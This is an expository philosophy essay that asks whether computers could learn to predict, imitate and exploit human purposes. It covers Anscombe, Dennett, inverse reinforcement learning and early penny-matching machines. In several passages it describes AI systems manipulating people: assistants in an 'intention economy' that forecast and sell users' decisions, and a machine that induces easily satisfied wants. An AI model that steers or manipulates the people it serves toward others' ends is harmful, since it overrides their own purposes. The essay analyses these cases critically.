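# Whether a powerful enough computer could learn to emulate and exploit human purposes

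## The argument and what its words mean

People do most things for a purpose, and onlookers can often tell what it is. When a woman carries a ladder to an apple tree in September, her neighbours can tell that she is going to pick apples. One can argue that a computer could learn to do the same on a far larger scale. Human purposes leave patterns in behaviour, and on this argument a machine with enough memory and a good enough method of finding patterns could learn them. It could then imitate human behaviour and use its predictions of what people will do to steer them. Critics think this argument overlooks something that human minds have and computers lack. Depending on the critic, that is a first-person point of view, a living body, or a kind of physics that no computation can reproduce.

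In December 2024 Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn published a paper on the commercial side of this possibility, which they call the "intention economy". A University of Cambridge article on their work describes assistants that would forecast people's decisions and sell the forecasts to companies before the people had made up their minds. An assistant might remark that its user had mentioned feeling overworked, and offer to book the cinema ticket they had talked about. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (2025) presents the idea as a change in an older trade-off between information and attention. Chaudhary and Penn called it an aspiration of the industry at the time, though Chaudhary warned of tools already in development to "forecast, and ultimately manipulate and commodify human plans and purposes". Forecasting a plan, manipulating it and having one are different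 abilities, and they need to be distinguished before anyone can say what a computer might or might not do.

### Aboutness, commitment and ends

Suppose Tomas leaves work early to buy salmon for his daughter's birthday dinner. He believes the shop shuts at eight, hopes it has salmon left, and remembers that his daughter hates mussels. His belief is about the shop, his hope is about the salmon, and his memory is about his daughter. Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the mind's capacity to represent an object, a quality of an object, or a situation.

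Franz Brentano, who brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874, held that all mental states are about something and that nothing else is. Part of his reason was that thoughts can be about things that are absent or don't exist. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both of them must exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed. Similarly, Tomas can hope for the last piece of salmon after someone else has bought it, although he can't carry it home. Brentano concluded that "no physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it". Anyone who agrees with him will find it hard to see how a computer, a physical device, could have thoughts about anything.

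An intention is narrower. Tomas intends to buy salmon, which means that he has committed himself to doing it, even though he may want a drink with his colleagues more than he wants to stand in a queue. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, made this commitment central, and Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) makes the point by denying that an intention is merely the strongest desire. Intentions have intentionality, which means that they are about something, in this case what the person is going to do. Beliefs, hopes and fears have intentionality too, but they do not commit anyone to doing anything. The two words are easy to confuse, partly because the adjective "intentional" can go with either.

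A purpose is the end for which a person acts, whether or not the person could state it. Tomas's purpose is to please his daughter, and he could say so if asked. A man who turns every conversation to his own achievements may be doing so to be admired, but would be offended to hear it. The notion also applies to behaviour simpler than deliberate human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in discussing levels of action, distinguishes the goal-directed activity of a spider, an example from Harry Frankfurt, from intentional action proper. This matters for a machine that learns from behaviour, because it might pick up purposes that the people concerned have never put into words.

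### One movement, many descriptions

The claim that purposes show in behaviour doesn't imply that a film of someone's movements would display them. Most philosophers learned why from Elizabeth Anscombe's short book *Intention* (1957), which set out to explain what it is to act with an intention, or, as Millgram (2026) puts it in *The Intention of Intention*, to do something on purpose. Anscombe proposed that an action is intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, gives examples of three senses. We answer "Why do you say the cafeteria has french fries today?" with evidence, such as a sign, "Why did the lights go out?" with a cause, such as a blown fuse, and "Why did he walk out of the lecture?" with his reason for acting, such as needing more coffee. Anscombe meant the last sense.

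Whether an action is intentional depends on how one describes it. In a passage that the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* reprints, a man can be truly described as sawing a plank, sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. He may know that he is sawing a plank but not that it belongs to Smith. If asked why he is sawing Smith's plank, he will reply that he did not know he was, and the question no longer applies. He therefore saws the plank intentionally but does not intentionally saw Smith's plank, even though there is only one act of sawing. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) makes the same point about Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man but did not intentionally strike his father, although the man was his father.

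In Anscombe's most famous case, a man is pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone else has poisoned the water, and he knows it. The house belongs to party chiefs who are exterminating the Jews, and the poisoner has told him that better men will take power if they die. As he pumps, his arm goes up and down, his muscles contract, a shadow moves across a rockery, and the pump clicks rhythmically. If asked why he is moving his arm, he will say that he is pumping. If asked why he is pumping, he may say that he is poisoning the people inside so that better men can govern. His answers put some descriptions of what he is doing in order, from the movement to the purpose it serves, but leave out the shadow and the clicks.

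A different man at the pump might know about the poison but say that he doesn't care and is only doing the job he is paid for. Philosophers disagree about whether he poisons the household intentionally. Anscombe held that his reply is not the sort of answer to "Why?" that marks an intentional action, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, he poisons the household intentionally without intending the harm. A camera trained on the pump would record the same thing for him as for the conspirator. But if both men learned that the water had become harmless, the conspirator would have no more reason to pump, while the hired man would carry on until the end of his shift. Anscombe made the closely related observation that nobody can be doing one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that the first will not bring about the second.

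So a machine would have to learn an intentional pattern, which is a regularity in behaviour that we describe by saying what the person believes, wants and plans. Such patterns cover what people would do if circumstances changed, as well as what they did. Anscombe said that the term "intentional" relates to a form of description of events, and Daniel Dennett later built a theory of mind, the "intentional stance", around such descriptions.

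### Predicting, imitating, having and exploiting

A machine might predict the behaviour that a human purpose leads to, imitate that behaviour, have such a purpose itself, or exploit the purpose. Exploiting it means predicting the person's responses and choosing actions so that those responses serve an end that is not the person's own. Imitation that extends to situations in which nobody has yet observed the person is usually called emulation, and it does not by itself imply that the machine has the person's mental states.

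Suppose that Tomas shops online and the shop's computer holds six years of his orders. Early in May, it predicts, with a probability of 0.7, that he will order salmon the following week. One year Tomas is ill, and the computer imitates him by filling in his order. It does this even though the situation is new. The salmon has sold out, so it chooses trout rather than mussels, and his wife thinks Tomas placed the order.

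The shop also wants to sell Tomas something extra, and the screen has room for one suggestion. The computer estimates that he will accept a bottle of wine with probability 0.30, at a profit of £4, and a cake with probability 0.10, at a profit of £9. Suggesting the wine earns the shop an average of 0.30 × £4 = £1.20, and suggesting the cake earns 0.10 × £9 = £0.90, so the computer suggests the wine. This exploits his purpose in the sense just defined, even if he is delighted with the bottle, because exploitation in that sense need not harm anyone.

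The computer can do all this without wanting the girl to have a happy birthday, committing itself to a dinner, or having a thought about either. A store of past orders, a way of turning them into probabilities and a list of profits would be enough. Some philosophers hold that a rich enough imitation of a purpose would amount to having one. Perhaps they are right, but the shop's computer can predict, imitate and exploit purposes either way.

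In an example from Anscombe, a man goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. At the end the two lists may be identical. The difference, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is in how each man corrects a mismatch. If butter is on the list but margarine is in the basket, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in his basket. A prediction of Tomas's order is like the detective's list, except that it is written in advance. If Tomas buys something else, the mistake is in the prediction, not in what he bought. Speaks draws the same contrast with a student who announces that he is going to fail an exam. If he is predicting, he can back it up with evidence, such as having failed all the others. If he is expressing an intention, he will give a reason for finding failure attractive, such as that it would annoy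 his parents.

A machine that exploits people is a slightly more complicated case, because it tries to change what ends up in the basket. But it works from the shop's list of profits.

At the start of the debate, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing distinguished imitating a mind from having one. He proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to tell which is which. He conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He thought this difference need not trouble anyone if the machine could play the game well.

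### The argument in four premises

1. Human purposes show in behaviour as regularities.
2. A machine with enough memory, enough data and layered pattern recognition can learn these regularities.
3. What the machine learns predicts how people will respond to things that the machine could do.
4. A machine that predicts responses and has an objective can choose the actions whose responses serve that objective.

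If all four premises are true, a powerful enough computer could exploit human purposes, and could emulate them to the extent that its learning allows. None of the premises requires the computer to have those purposes.

The argument needs Premise 1 to claim only that behaviour is good evidence of purposes, and it can leave open what purposes are. Anscombe wanted any inquiry into intention to start with what a person actually does, before turning to the contents of the mind. Speaks objects that we can learn about a thing through its effects even if the thing doesn't depend on them, as physicists learn about electrons from blips on a measuring device. The argument is consistent with his point.

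Turing's paper contains a precursor to premise 2. He considered machines that move in distinct steps from one state to another, so that a table can list which state follows from each state and input. Given the table, a digital computer can work out what such a machine will do. With enough storage and speed, and the right programme, it can mimic the machine so well that an interrogator could not tell them apart. This result falls short of premise 2 in two ways. First, Turing took the table as given, whereas a machine that learns human purposes has to find the regularities itself from examples. Second, he admitted that, strictly speaking, no machine moves in distinct steps, since everything moves continuously, so the result applies to people only if they are enough like his idealised machines.

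"Layered pattern recognition" refers to a way of closing the first of these gaps. In *How to Create a Mind*, Ray Kurzweil describes hierarchical thinking as the ability to understand a structure of diverse elements, represent it with one symbol, and use that symbol as an element in a more elaborate structure. Letters combine into words this way, and words into sentences. Perhaps movements also combine into errands, and errands into a birthday. It is less clear how much data this would take, and what kind. According to a passage on the Wolfram Science site, large-scale recordings of people's experiences might supply some of what a system needs to emulate human thinking. The passage also suggests that, for real accuracy, the system might have to interact with the world much as a human does, and so reproduce many details of human biology.

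Premise 3 requires more than premise 2, though the difference is easy to miss. A computer may learn from Tomas's orders that he buys wine whenever he buys salmon. If he does so only because his brother comes to dinner on those evenings, a suggestion on the screen will change nothing. The suggestion may also irritate him, so that he goes to another shop. A machine that has learned what people do when left alone may therefore still predict poorly how they respond to prompts. Premise 3 requires a response model, which is a learned function from a person's situation and history to the probabilities of what the person does next. The situation has to include the machine's own actions.

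Premise 4 then requires little more than arithmetic. P(r | s, h, a) is the probability that a person with history h, in situation s, gives response r if the machine takes action a, and V(r) is the value of that response by the machine's objective. For each action open to it, the machine sums P(r | s, h, a) × V(r) over all responses, and it takes the action with the highest total. The sum for the wine was a small case of this, with a refusal worth nothing.

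P does not supply V. A perfect model of Tomas would contain no instruction to sell him anything. A health service could use the same probabilities, value low-salt meals instead of profit, and make quite different suggestions. The objective has to come from a designer, as with the shop; from a user, such as a campaign manager who asks for messages that will keep the other side's voters at home; or from training, which can leave a system with a tendency that nobody wrote down. In the University of Cambridge article, Chaudhary and Penn name platforms, advertisers, businesses and political organisations among those who might want conversations steered on their behalf.

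The objections apply to different parts of the argument. John Searle and Lynne Rudder Baker, who argue from the first-person perspective, deny that a computer could have purposes of its own. Hubert Dreyfus, who argues from the role of the body, denies premise 2 because he thinks a digital computer working by rules cannot acquire the know-how behind ordinary human conduct. Roger Penrose also denies premise 2 and the possibility of complete imitation, because he thinks human understanding depends on quantum processes in the brain that no computation can reproduce.

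## Reading purposes from behaviour

Premise 1 is that human purposes show in behaviour as regularities. Everyday life seems to support this, since people predict what others will do by considering what they want. But some philosophers suspect that observers impose the regularities on the behaviour. Computer scientists who tried to infer people's wants from their actions ran into another problem, because any course of behaviour fits many different sets of wants.

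### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. We take the "physical stance" when we work from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, as a cook does to predict what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. We take the "design stance" when we assume that the thing will behave as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but if someone has pumped it full of liquid helium, we have to go back to physics. We take the "intentional stance" when we treat the thing as a rational agent.

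To take the intentional stance, we first decide to treat something as a rational agent. We then work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world. Dennett's rule is to assume it believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. Next we work out what it ought to want, starting with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adding whatever it believes will help it get these. Finally, we predict that it will act to get what it wants, given what it believes. We start by assuming perfect rationality and assume less when the case requires it. False beliefs and strange desires need a special explanation, such as that somebody lied to the person.

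Suppose Tomas wants salmon for his daughter's birthday. He has used the same fish shop for years, so he probably knows it shuts at eight. At twenty to eight he is still at his desk. Anyone who knows this can predict that he is about to leave in a hurry, without knowing anything about his muscles or nerves.

Predictions of this kind are usually rough. Dennett says that the rules allow very many moves in a typical chess position, but only perhaps half a dozen have any merit, and the intentional stance narrows the prediction to those. We can't use it to predict the exact trades a stockbroker will make today, but we may be able to predict confidently that he won't buy shares in utilities.

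The intentional stance can be applied to anything, but with people it gives us predictions that we did not have before and mostly have no other practical way to get. With a lectern, it tells us nothing new. We could correctly predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, but we already knew that it would stay put, and we chose the belief and the desire to fit.

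Dennett went further and claimed that having beliefs just means being something whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in quantity. Philosophers who think that real aboutness must be intrinsic to a system reject this, but premise 1 requires only that the method works on people because it picks out something real in their behaviour.

### What makes a pattern real

Ten years later, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offered a test for whether there is a pattern to find. He had a computer program print six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, making five black bars down the picture, and the program spoiled some of the dots at random. We can transmit any such picture by listing its dots, which takes 900 bits. If the program has spoiled only a few dots, sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes fewer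 bits. On Dennett's definition, data contain a pattern if there is a description of them that is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

The saving shrinks as the noise grows. If one dot in ten has the wrong colour, an efficient code for the exceptions takes about 420 bits, and the rule might take a few dozen more, so we save about half. If half the dots have the wrong colour, the exceptions alone take about 900 bits and we save nothing. The bars had disappeared in this way from the noisiest of Dennett's six pictures, though the same program had printed all six.

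Dennett used the Game of Life, a grid of square cells invented by the mathematician John Conway, to move his argument from dots to minds. Each cell is on or off. At each tick, a cell keeps its state if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, is on if exactly three are, and is off otherwise. Anyone who applies this rule patiently can predict the grid's whole future without error. In principle, the cells can be arranged to work as a general-purpose computer, which can play chess. Dennett quotes an estimate that this arrangement would take about 10 trillion cells and, with cells a millimetre wide, would fill a screen three kilometres across.

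Someone who knew only the rule for the cells could predict what this screen will show only by following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who realised that the screen was playing chess could look for White's best move and have a good guess in a minute. The guess might be wrong, because the program may play badly or a stray group of cells may break the machine. Dennett thinks this approach saves about as much work when we predict people. We predict without effort that a man will duck if we throw a brick at him, but nobody could ever trace the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from there to his legs.

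Describing behaviour in terms of beliefs also lets us predict what would happen if we changed something, which matters for premise 3. Dennett imagines a restaurant with "Free Lunch" written in its window. The sign will draw more people in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by in New York will come to believe that there is a free lunch. What the sign means to the people who read it is a better guide to the size of the crowd than the colour of its letters.

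### Patterns in the eye of the beholder

Robert Nozick, another philosopher, objected to Dennett's view by imagining Martians who understand us as thoroughly as clever engineers understand thermostats. They follow every particle on Wall Street and can predict days in advance which ink marks will record the closing price, without needing to think of a broker as wanting or believing anything. From their point of view, it seems, we would have no beliefs, so whether we have any would depend on how clever the onlooker is.

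Dennett replied that these Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a broker order 500 shares in General Motors by telephone, having predicted every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. He could have dialled with his thumb or worded the order differently, or a colleague could have rung instead. There are indefinitely many ways of ordering 500 shares, and they all have much the same effect on the market. Martians who saw only particles would not know this, so they would have to repeat the whole calculation for a broker who dialled with his thumb.

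Dennett imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Mrs Gardner answers the phone, learns that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts this too, but only after calculating the whole journey, including how the car brakes in time to avoid a crash at a junction five miles away. The Martian can't understand how the human did it. Dennett admits a flaw in the story, since a Martian who bets against a human already treats that human as having beliefs.

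Onlookers choose whether to take the intentional stance, but Dennett thinks that whether it works is not up to them. Richard Rorty, as Dennett presents him, might answer that it only seems to work because people who explain each other this way keep assuring one another that it does. Dennett compares this with astrology, whose followers also think they see patterns everywhere. He says nobody has become rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them. On this test, a real pattern improves our bets, and we can check that without first agreeing on what beliefs are.

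This seems right to me, but Dennett concedes that bets may not settle which pattern is right.

 

Dennett holds that two people could have different views of what someone believes and wants, yet predict her behaviour equally well indefinitely, and that no deeper fact would then make one view, rather than the other, a description of her real beliefs. In his example, Brown and Jones both know a woman called Ella well, and each predicts her behaviour far better than chance. Their views of her agree in outline but differ in places, and one day Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself while Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can put his error down to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster.

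Critics have found this too loose. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) objects that it is unclear how far Dennett is committed to the reality of beliefs. It proposes a stricter test, under which a physical system properly has a pattern only if a short program is enough to interpret the system as having it. McAllister had put a similar worry to other philosophers of science, asking how we can tell which of the many patterns in data are evidence of something in the world.

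The case of Ella does not refute Premise 1, because a machine that predicted her as well as either man does would have learned a regularity in her behaviour. The case is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to learn her real intentions from her behaviour.

### Working back from actions to goals

A machine can't work out what a rational agent ought to do until someone puts the problem into numbers. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) did this for simple goals in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. Inverse planning reverses the usual process of finding actions that would achieve a goal. It starts from the actions and works out which goals would have made them likely.

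It needs a rule for how people choose. Baker and colleagues assume that people tend to take the better action but don't always do so:

P(action | goal) is proportional to exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The value is usually negative, because it counts the cost of reaching the goal. The number β measures how consistently the person picks the better action. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and if β is large, the person almost always takes the best action. Bayes' rule then turns the probability of the action given the goal into the probability of the goal given the action:

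P(goal | action) is proportional to P(action | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, which is how likely the goal was before anyone saw the action.

Suppose Tomas walks to the same place every Saturday. His neighbour knows it is either the café or the library, and thinks the two equally likely. At the end of the street Tomas can turn left or right. If he is going to the café, turning left is worth −2 and turning right, which is a detour, is worth −4. The library is equally far either way, so both turns are worth −3 if he is going there. With β = 1, he turns left with probability exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−4)), or about 0.88, if he is going to the café, and with probability 0.5 if he is going to the library.

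| Goal | Value of left | Value of right | Probability of turning left | Probability of goal after one left turn | Probability of goal after two left turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | −2 | −4 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Library | −3 | −3 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The 0.64 is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.50), since the equal priors cancel. A right turn on the first Saturday would have lowered the probability that Tomas was going to the café to 0.19. Even if he never took a detour, one left turn could raise it only to two thirds, because people going to the library turn left half the time.

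The neighbour can predict the third Saturday by averaging over the two goals. The probability of another left turn is 0.76 × 0.88 + 0.24 × 0.50, or about 0.79. If workmen have dug up the left-hand pavement, adding 3 to the cost of going that way, the same calculation gives a left turn a probability of only about 0.21. Someone who had only counted left turns would still expect Tomas to turn left. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) used inferred goals to predict what an agent will do when its surroundings change.

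A purpose of this kind is also a real pattern by Dennett's test. A log of Tomas's turns takes one bit per Saturday if we know nothing about him. If we know that he is going to the café, and so turns left with probability 0.88, an efficient code needs about 0.53 bits per Saturday on average. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image* explains this connection between short descriptions and Bayesian inference in more detail.

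To find out whether people reason in this way, Baker and colleagues showed 16 volunteers short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. A wall, sometimes with a gap in it, stood in the way. The animation paused partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was. When the dot went round a solid wall, they rated goals A and B about equally likely. When it went round a wall with a gap, they gave B a lower rating, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. Once the dot turned towards B, they quickly changed their minds. Of the models the researchers compared, the one that allowed the dot to change its goal along the way best matched the ratings.

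The volunteers were judging the goals of dots moving in a maze, and the researchers had given both them and the models a list of the possible goals. The experiment is therefore good evidence that goals can be computed from movements, and that people do something similar. It is weaker evidence that a machine could find out why someone left a marriage or joined a party, because nobody can give it a list of the possible reasons.

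Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to work without a short list of possible purposes. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a program learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) started with behaviour they assumed to be the best possible and tried to infer the reward function behind it. They found that many reward functions fit any such behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, for example, because then no action is better than any other. They suggested choosing a reward function that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. Ramachandran and Amir instead gave each reward function a probability, based on prior knowledge and the observed actions.

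### Why behaviour does not fix purposes

These methods assume that people choose well, or at least that their mistakes are random. But many human mistakes are systematic. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. To infer someone's purposes, a machine therefore has to learn both what the person wants and how those wants lead to actions.

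Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't determine both what a person wants and how they turn those wants into actions. They call the step from wants to actions a "planner". A planner p takes a reward function R, which represents the wants, and produces a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every possible situation, so that p(R) = π. The machine is given π and has to work out p and R, which is a bit like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to find both. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy.

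Suppose we reverse the sign of every value, so that when Tomas is going to the café, turning left is worth 2 and turning right is worth 4, and we also reverse the sign of β, so that it is −1. The choice rule uses only β times the value, and −1 × 2 is the same as 1 × −2, so Tomas still turns left with probability 0.88, and every other probability in the table stays the same. But the explanation is now that Tomas would be better off going the long way round, and turns left because he tends to do whatever serves him worst. Watching him on more Saturdays could not show which explanation is right.

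Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second explanation. They measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The second explanation reverses the signs of both planner and reward, which takes only a few extra symbols, so it is about as simple as the original.

Worse, some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that he is perfectly rational and wants, in each situation, to do exactly what he does. Any explanation of the behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, and these two contain hardly anything else. A sensible explanation would also have to specify how strong each of the person's biases is, and account for why, for instance, an irrelevant number affects what people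 will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer than the absurd ones. They conjecture this last step but prove the others, given a programming language in which the basic operations are short.

The result also limits Dennett's test. A short description may establish that someone's behaviour has a pattern, but the shortest description may leave out the person's purposes.

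### Ways round the result

People can tell what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observing behaviour. Dennett's method explicitly makes such an assumption, starting from perfect rationality and revising downward. Experiments that Baker and colleagues review suggest that people assume rationality from early in life, because infants between six and twelve months old expect a moving shape to take an efficient route to its goal.

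A machine could start with the same assumption. Suppose someone has watched Tomas walk to the café many times and knows that he turns left 88 times in 100. The logarithm of 88/12 is about 2, and by the choice rule this equals β times the difference in value between left and right. If β is 1, left is better by 2. If β is 2, it is better by 1, and if β is −1, it is worse by 2. Assuming that β is positive therefore rules out the reversed story, and knowing β fixes the difference exactly. The problem is harder when an action now affects the choices available later. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't determine the reward in such cases, and they offer a solution for a class of problems in which choices are noisy in much this way. Their solution assumes that the form of the noise is known,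 so it doesn't help when the form of a person's mistakes is unknown.

Asking Tomas where he is going might help the neighbour, but his answer is behaviour too, and a perverse enough planner could produce any answer. In practice, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, people's reports of their own values also change with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

We might also look inside a person to find their purpose. In one example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house, which only an unlikely pair of tens could beat. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice may stay in because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Her action is the same either way, but someone who could read the steps that led to it could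 tell which purpose she had. This might be easy with a computer program, but with a brain we would first have to know which of its states represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner.

A machine could also learn people's biases along with their wants. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers someone's preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. They also describe a later method that starts by assuming noisy rationality and adjusts for the systematic mistakes it finds. Both methods need initial assumptions that the behaviour doesn't supply, but so does most learning from data, which isn't considered hopeless for that reason. The theorem rules out only a machine that learns what people want without starting from any assumptions about how they choose.

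### What an exploiter needs and what a helper needs

The exploiter in premise 4 chooses its actions using a sum that does not include the person's own wants. If we reverse the signs of both Tomas's values and his β, the probabilities stay the same, so the shop recommends the same bottle of wine. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that a machine already knows the whole policy, and observe that it can learn nothing more from watching because it can already predict every action. Such a machine would be able to exploit people perfectly without knowing what any of them want.

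Behaviour alone is much less useful for helping someone than for exploiting him. Consider a man who places bets on his phone every payday. He may enjoy it and be able to afford it, or he may want to save the money but be unable to resist. Both explanations fit his record, and both imply that he will accept a bonus offer with a probability of, say, 0.4. If the company makes £10 on average when he accepts, the offer is worth £4 to it either way, so it doesn't need to know which explanation is true. His sister, who wants to help him, does need to know, because she should leave him alone if he is enjoying himself and help him block the app if he can't resist.

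Even a machine that tried to serve people could end up manipulating them. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the sales that people like the product. They also describe a machine that is almost certain of what a person wants but assigns a small probability to the person's wants being whatever they appear to be after manipulation. If the machine can induce a want that is very easy to satisfy, the gain may be large enough to outweigh the small probability, and the machine will manipulate the person.

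It might seem to follow that exploiters can ignore purposes altogether. They could if they knew how people would respond in every situation, but real companies have only records of some situations. Two explanations that fit those records equally well may then lead to different predictions about a new case. (The reversed story about Tomas is an exception, because it gives the same predictions everywhere.)

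Suppose a new law requires every betting offer to come with a button that locks the account for good. A man who enjoys betting will ignore the button, but one who wants to stop may well press it. If there is a 50% chance that he presses it, and his future bets are worth £300 to the company, then an offer that used to earn £4 now carries an expected loss of £150. The company can't tell from its records which man it is dealing with, because nobody had such a button before.

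The company could correct its response model by testing the new offer on a few hundred customers, but it would learn nothing about what they want. It would have to repeat the test after every important change, and would lose some customers each time. With a correct account of their purposes, it could have predicted the result, as the neighbour who knew about the café could predict what Tomas would do when the workmen dug up the pavement.

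## What memory and a hierarchy of pattern recognisers can do

Premise 2 is that a machine with enough memory, enough data and layered pattern recognition can learn the regularities in what people do. By 1953 engineers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, had machines that did this on a tiny scale. One had about as much memory as a computer now uses to store two letters.

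### Machines that guessed heads or tails

The machines played matching pennies. Each player secretly chooses heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other if they differ. David Hagelbarger built the first machine. His 1956 paper about it, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, presents it as a step towards computers that adjust to a changing environment and so might be useful to an industry serving many people with changing needs and desires.

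In *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) point out that a player of this game who chooses at random with equal odds will break even on average, whatever the opponent does. To do better, a machine has to predict its opponent, which it can do because people are bad at choosing randomly.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then built a simpler version. LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* quotes a memo in which he remarks that the machine's method of play is closer to Edgar Allan Poe's than to that of John von Neumann, a founder of game theory. Poe wrote about a schoolboy who won at a guessing game by judging how clever his opponents were.

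Shannon's machine recorded whether the player won the play before last, whether she then repeated her choice or switched, and whether she won again. This gives eight possible situations, which Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) lists from the memo. For each situation, the machine stored what the player did the last time it arose and whether she had done the same the time before. If she had done the same thing both times, the machine played as if she would do it again. Otherwise it played at random.

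Stanford University gives the example of a player who has won, repeated her choice and lost. If she switched the last two times this happened, the machine predicts that she will switch again. Two bits for each of eight situations make 16 bits, the figure Poole gives for the whole memory in *Book review*.

Hagelbarger's machine used the same eight situations, but from its own side of the game. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how it kept a counter for each situation. The counter went up by one whenever repeating the machine's last choice would have won, and down by one whenever switching would have won. It stayed between −3 and +3, so old habits soon stopped affecting the machine's choices. If the machine had won its last two plays in a situation, it followed the counter. If it had won only one of them, it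 followed the counter with odds of three to one, and if it had lost both, it played at random.

Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or 53.3%. The edge is small, but luck alone would produce it less than once in a billion tries. According to Poole, Shannon's machine beat everyone who played it. When the engineers connected the two machines and let them play several thousand games, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues simulated both in software and got almost the same result, an average of 55.8 to 44.2 over 100 plays.

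These machines exploited people in the sense used here, because the players were trying to be unpredictable and the machines scored points when they failed. But the machines had learned only habits and had no information about why anyone was playing. Their builders had also decided in advance which eight situations mattered. Unlike the networks that Amir Dezfouli and colleagues trained decades later, the machines did not plan ahead to shape a player's future choices.

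Players could also exploit the machines. According to Stanford University, a player can beat Shannon's machine by keeping track of its memory, repeating a pattern twice and then breaking it just as the machine begins to follow it. Hardly anyone can keep track of the machine's memory in their head.

Tian and colleagues' program comes closer to modelling a purpose, because it assumes that the player is trying to win and models how far ahead she reasons. A level-0 player expects her opponent to repeat the last choice. A level-1 player expects a level-0 opponent and picks the best reply, a level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent, and so on. After each round, the program uses Bayes' rule to estimate the player's level and how winning or losing tends to change it. It beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

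### Why a bigger table is not enough

Adding memory for a bigger table would not be enough to get from pennies to birthdays, because the number of rows multiplies with each fact the table covers. Shannon's table covered three yes-or-no facts, so it had eight rows. A table of all possible histories of 100 two-way choices would need 2^100 rows, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A table for language would need far more. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^100 = 10^400 possible texts of 100 words, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

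Even with unlimited memory, there would not be enough data to fill the table. If eight billion people each made one two-way choice every second for eighty years, they would make about 2 × 10^19 choices. Even if each choice completed a different history of 100 choices, they would fill only about one row in sixty billion. Nearly everybody's history differs at least slightly from all those recorded, so their row would be empty.

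The same shortage appears in matching pennies. Breazu and colleagues wrote a third program, which searches the game so far for earlier stretches that match the most recent plays. It then predicts from the longest match that favours one choice. The program beat Shannon's machine by about 57 to 43 over 100 plays. But in ten games of 200 plays each, it based only 12 of its 2,000 predictions on a match five plays long, and none on a longer one. Longer stretches hardly ever recurred, so a larger memory would have added almost nothing.

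### The machine with every answer written down

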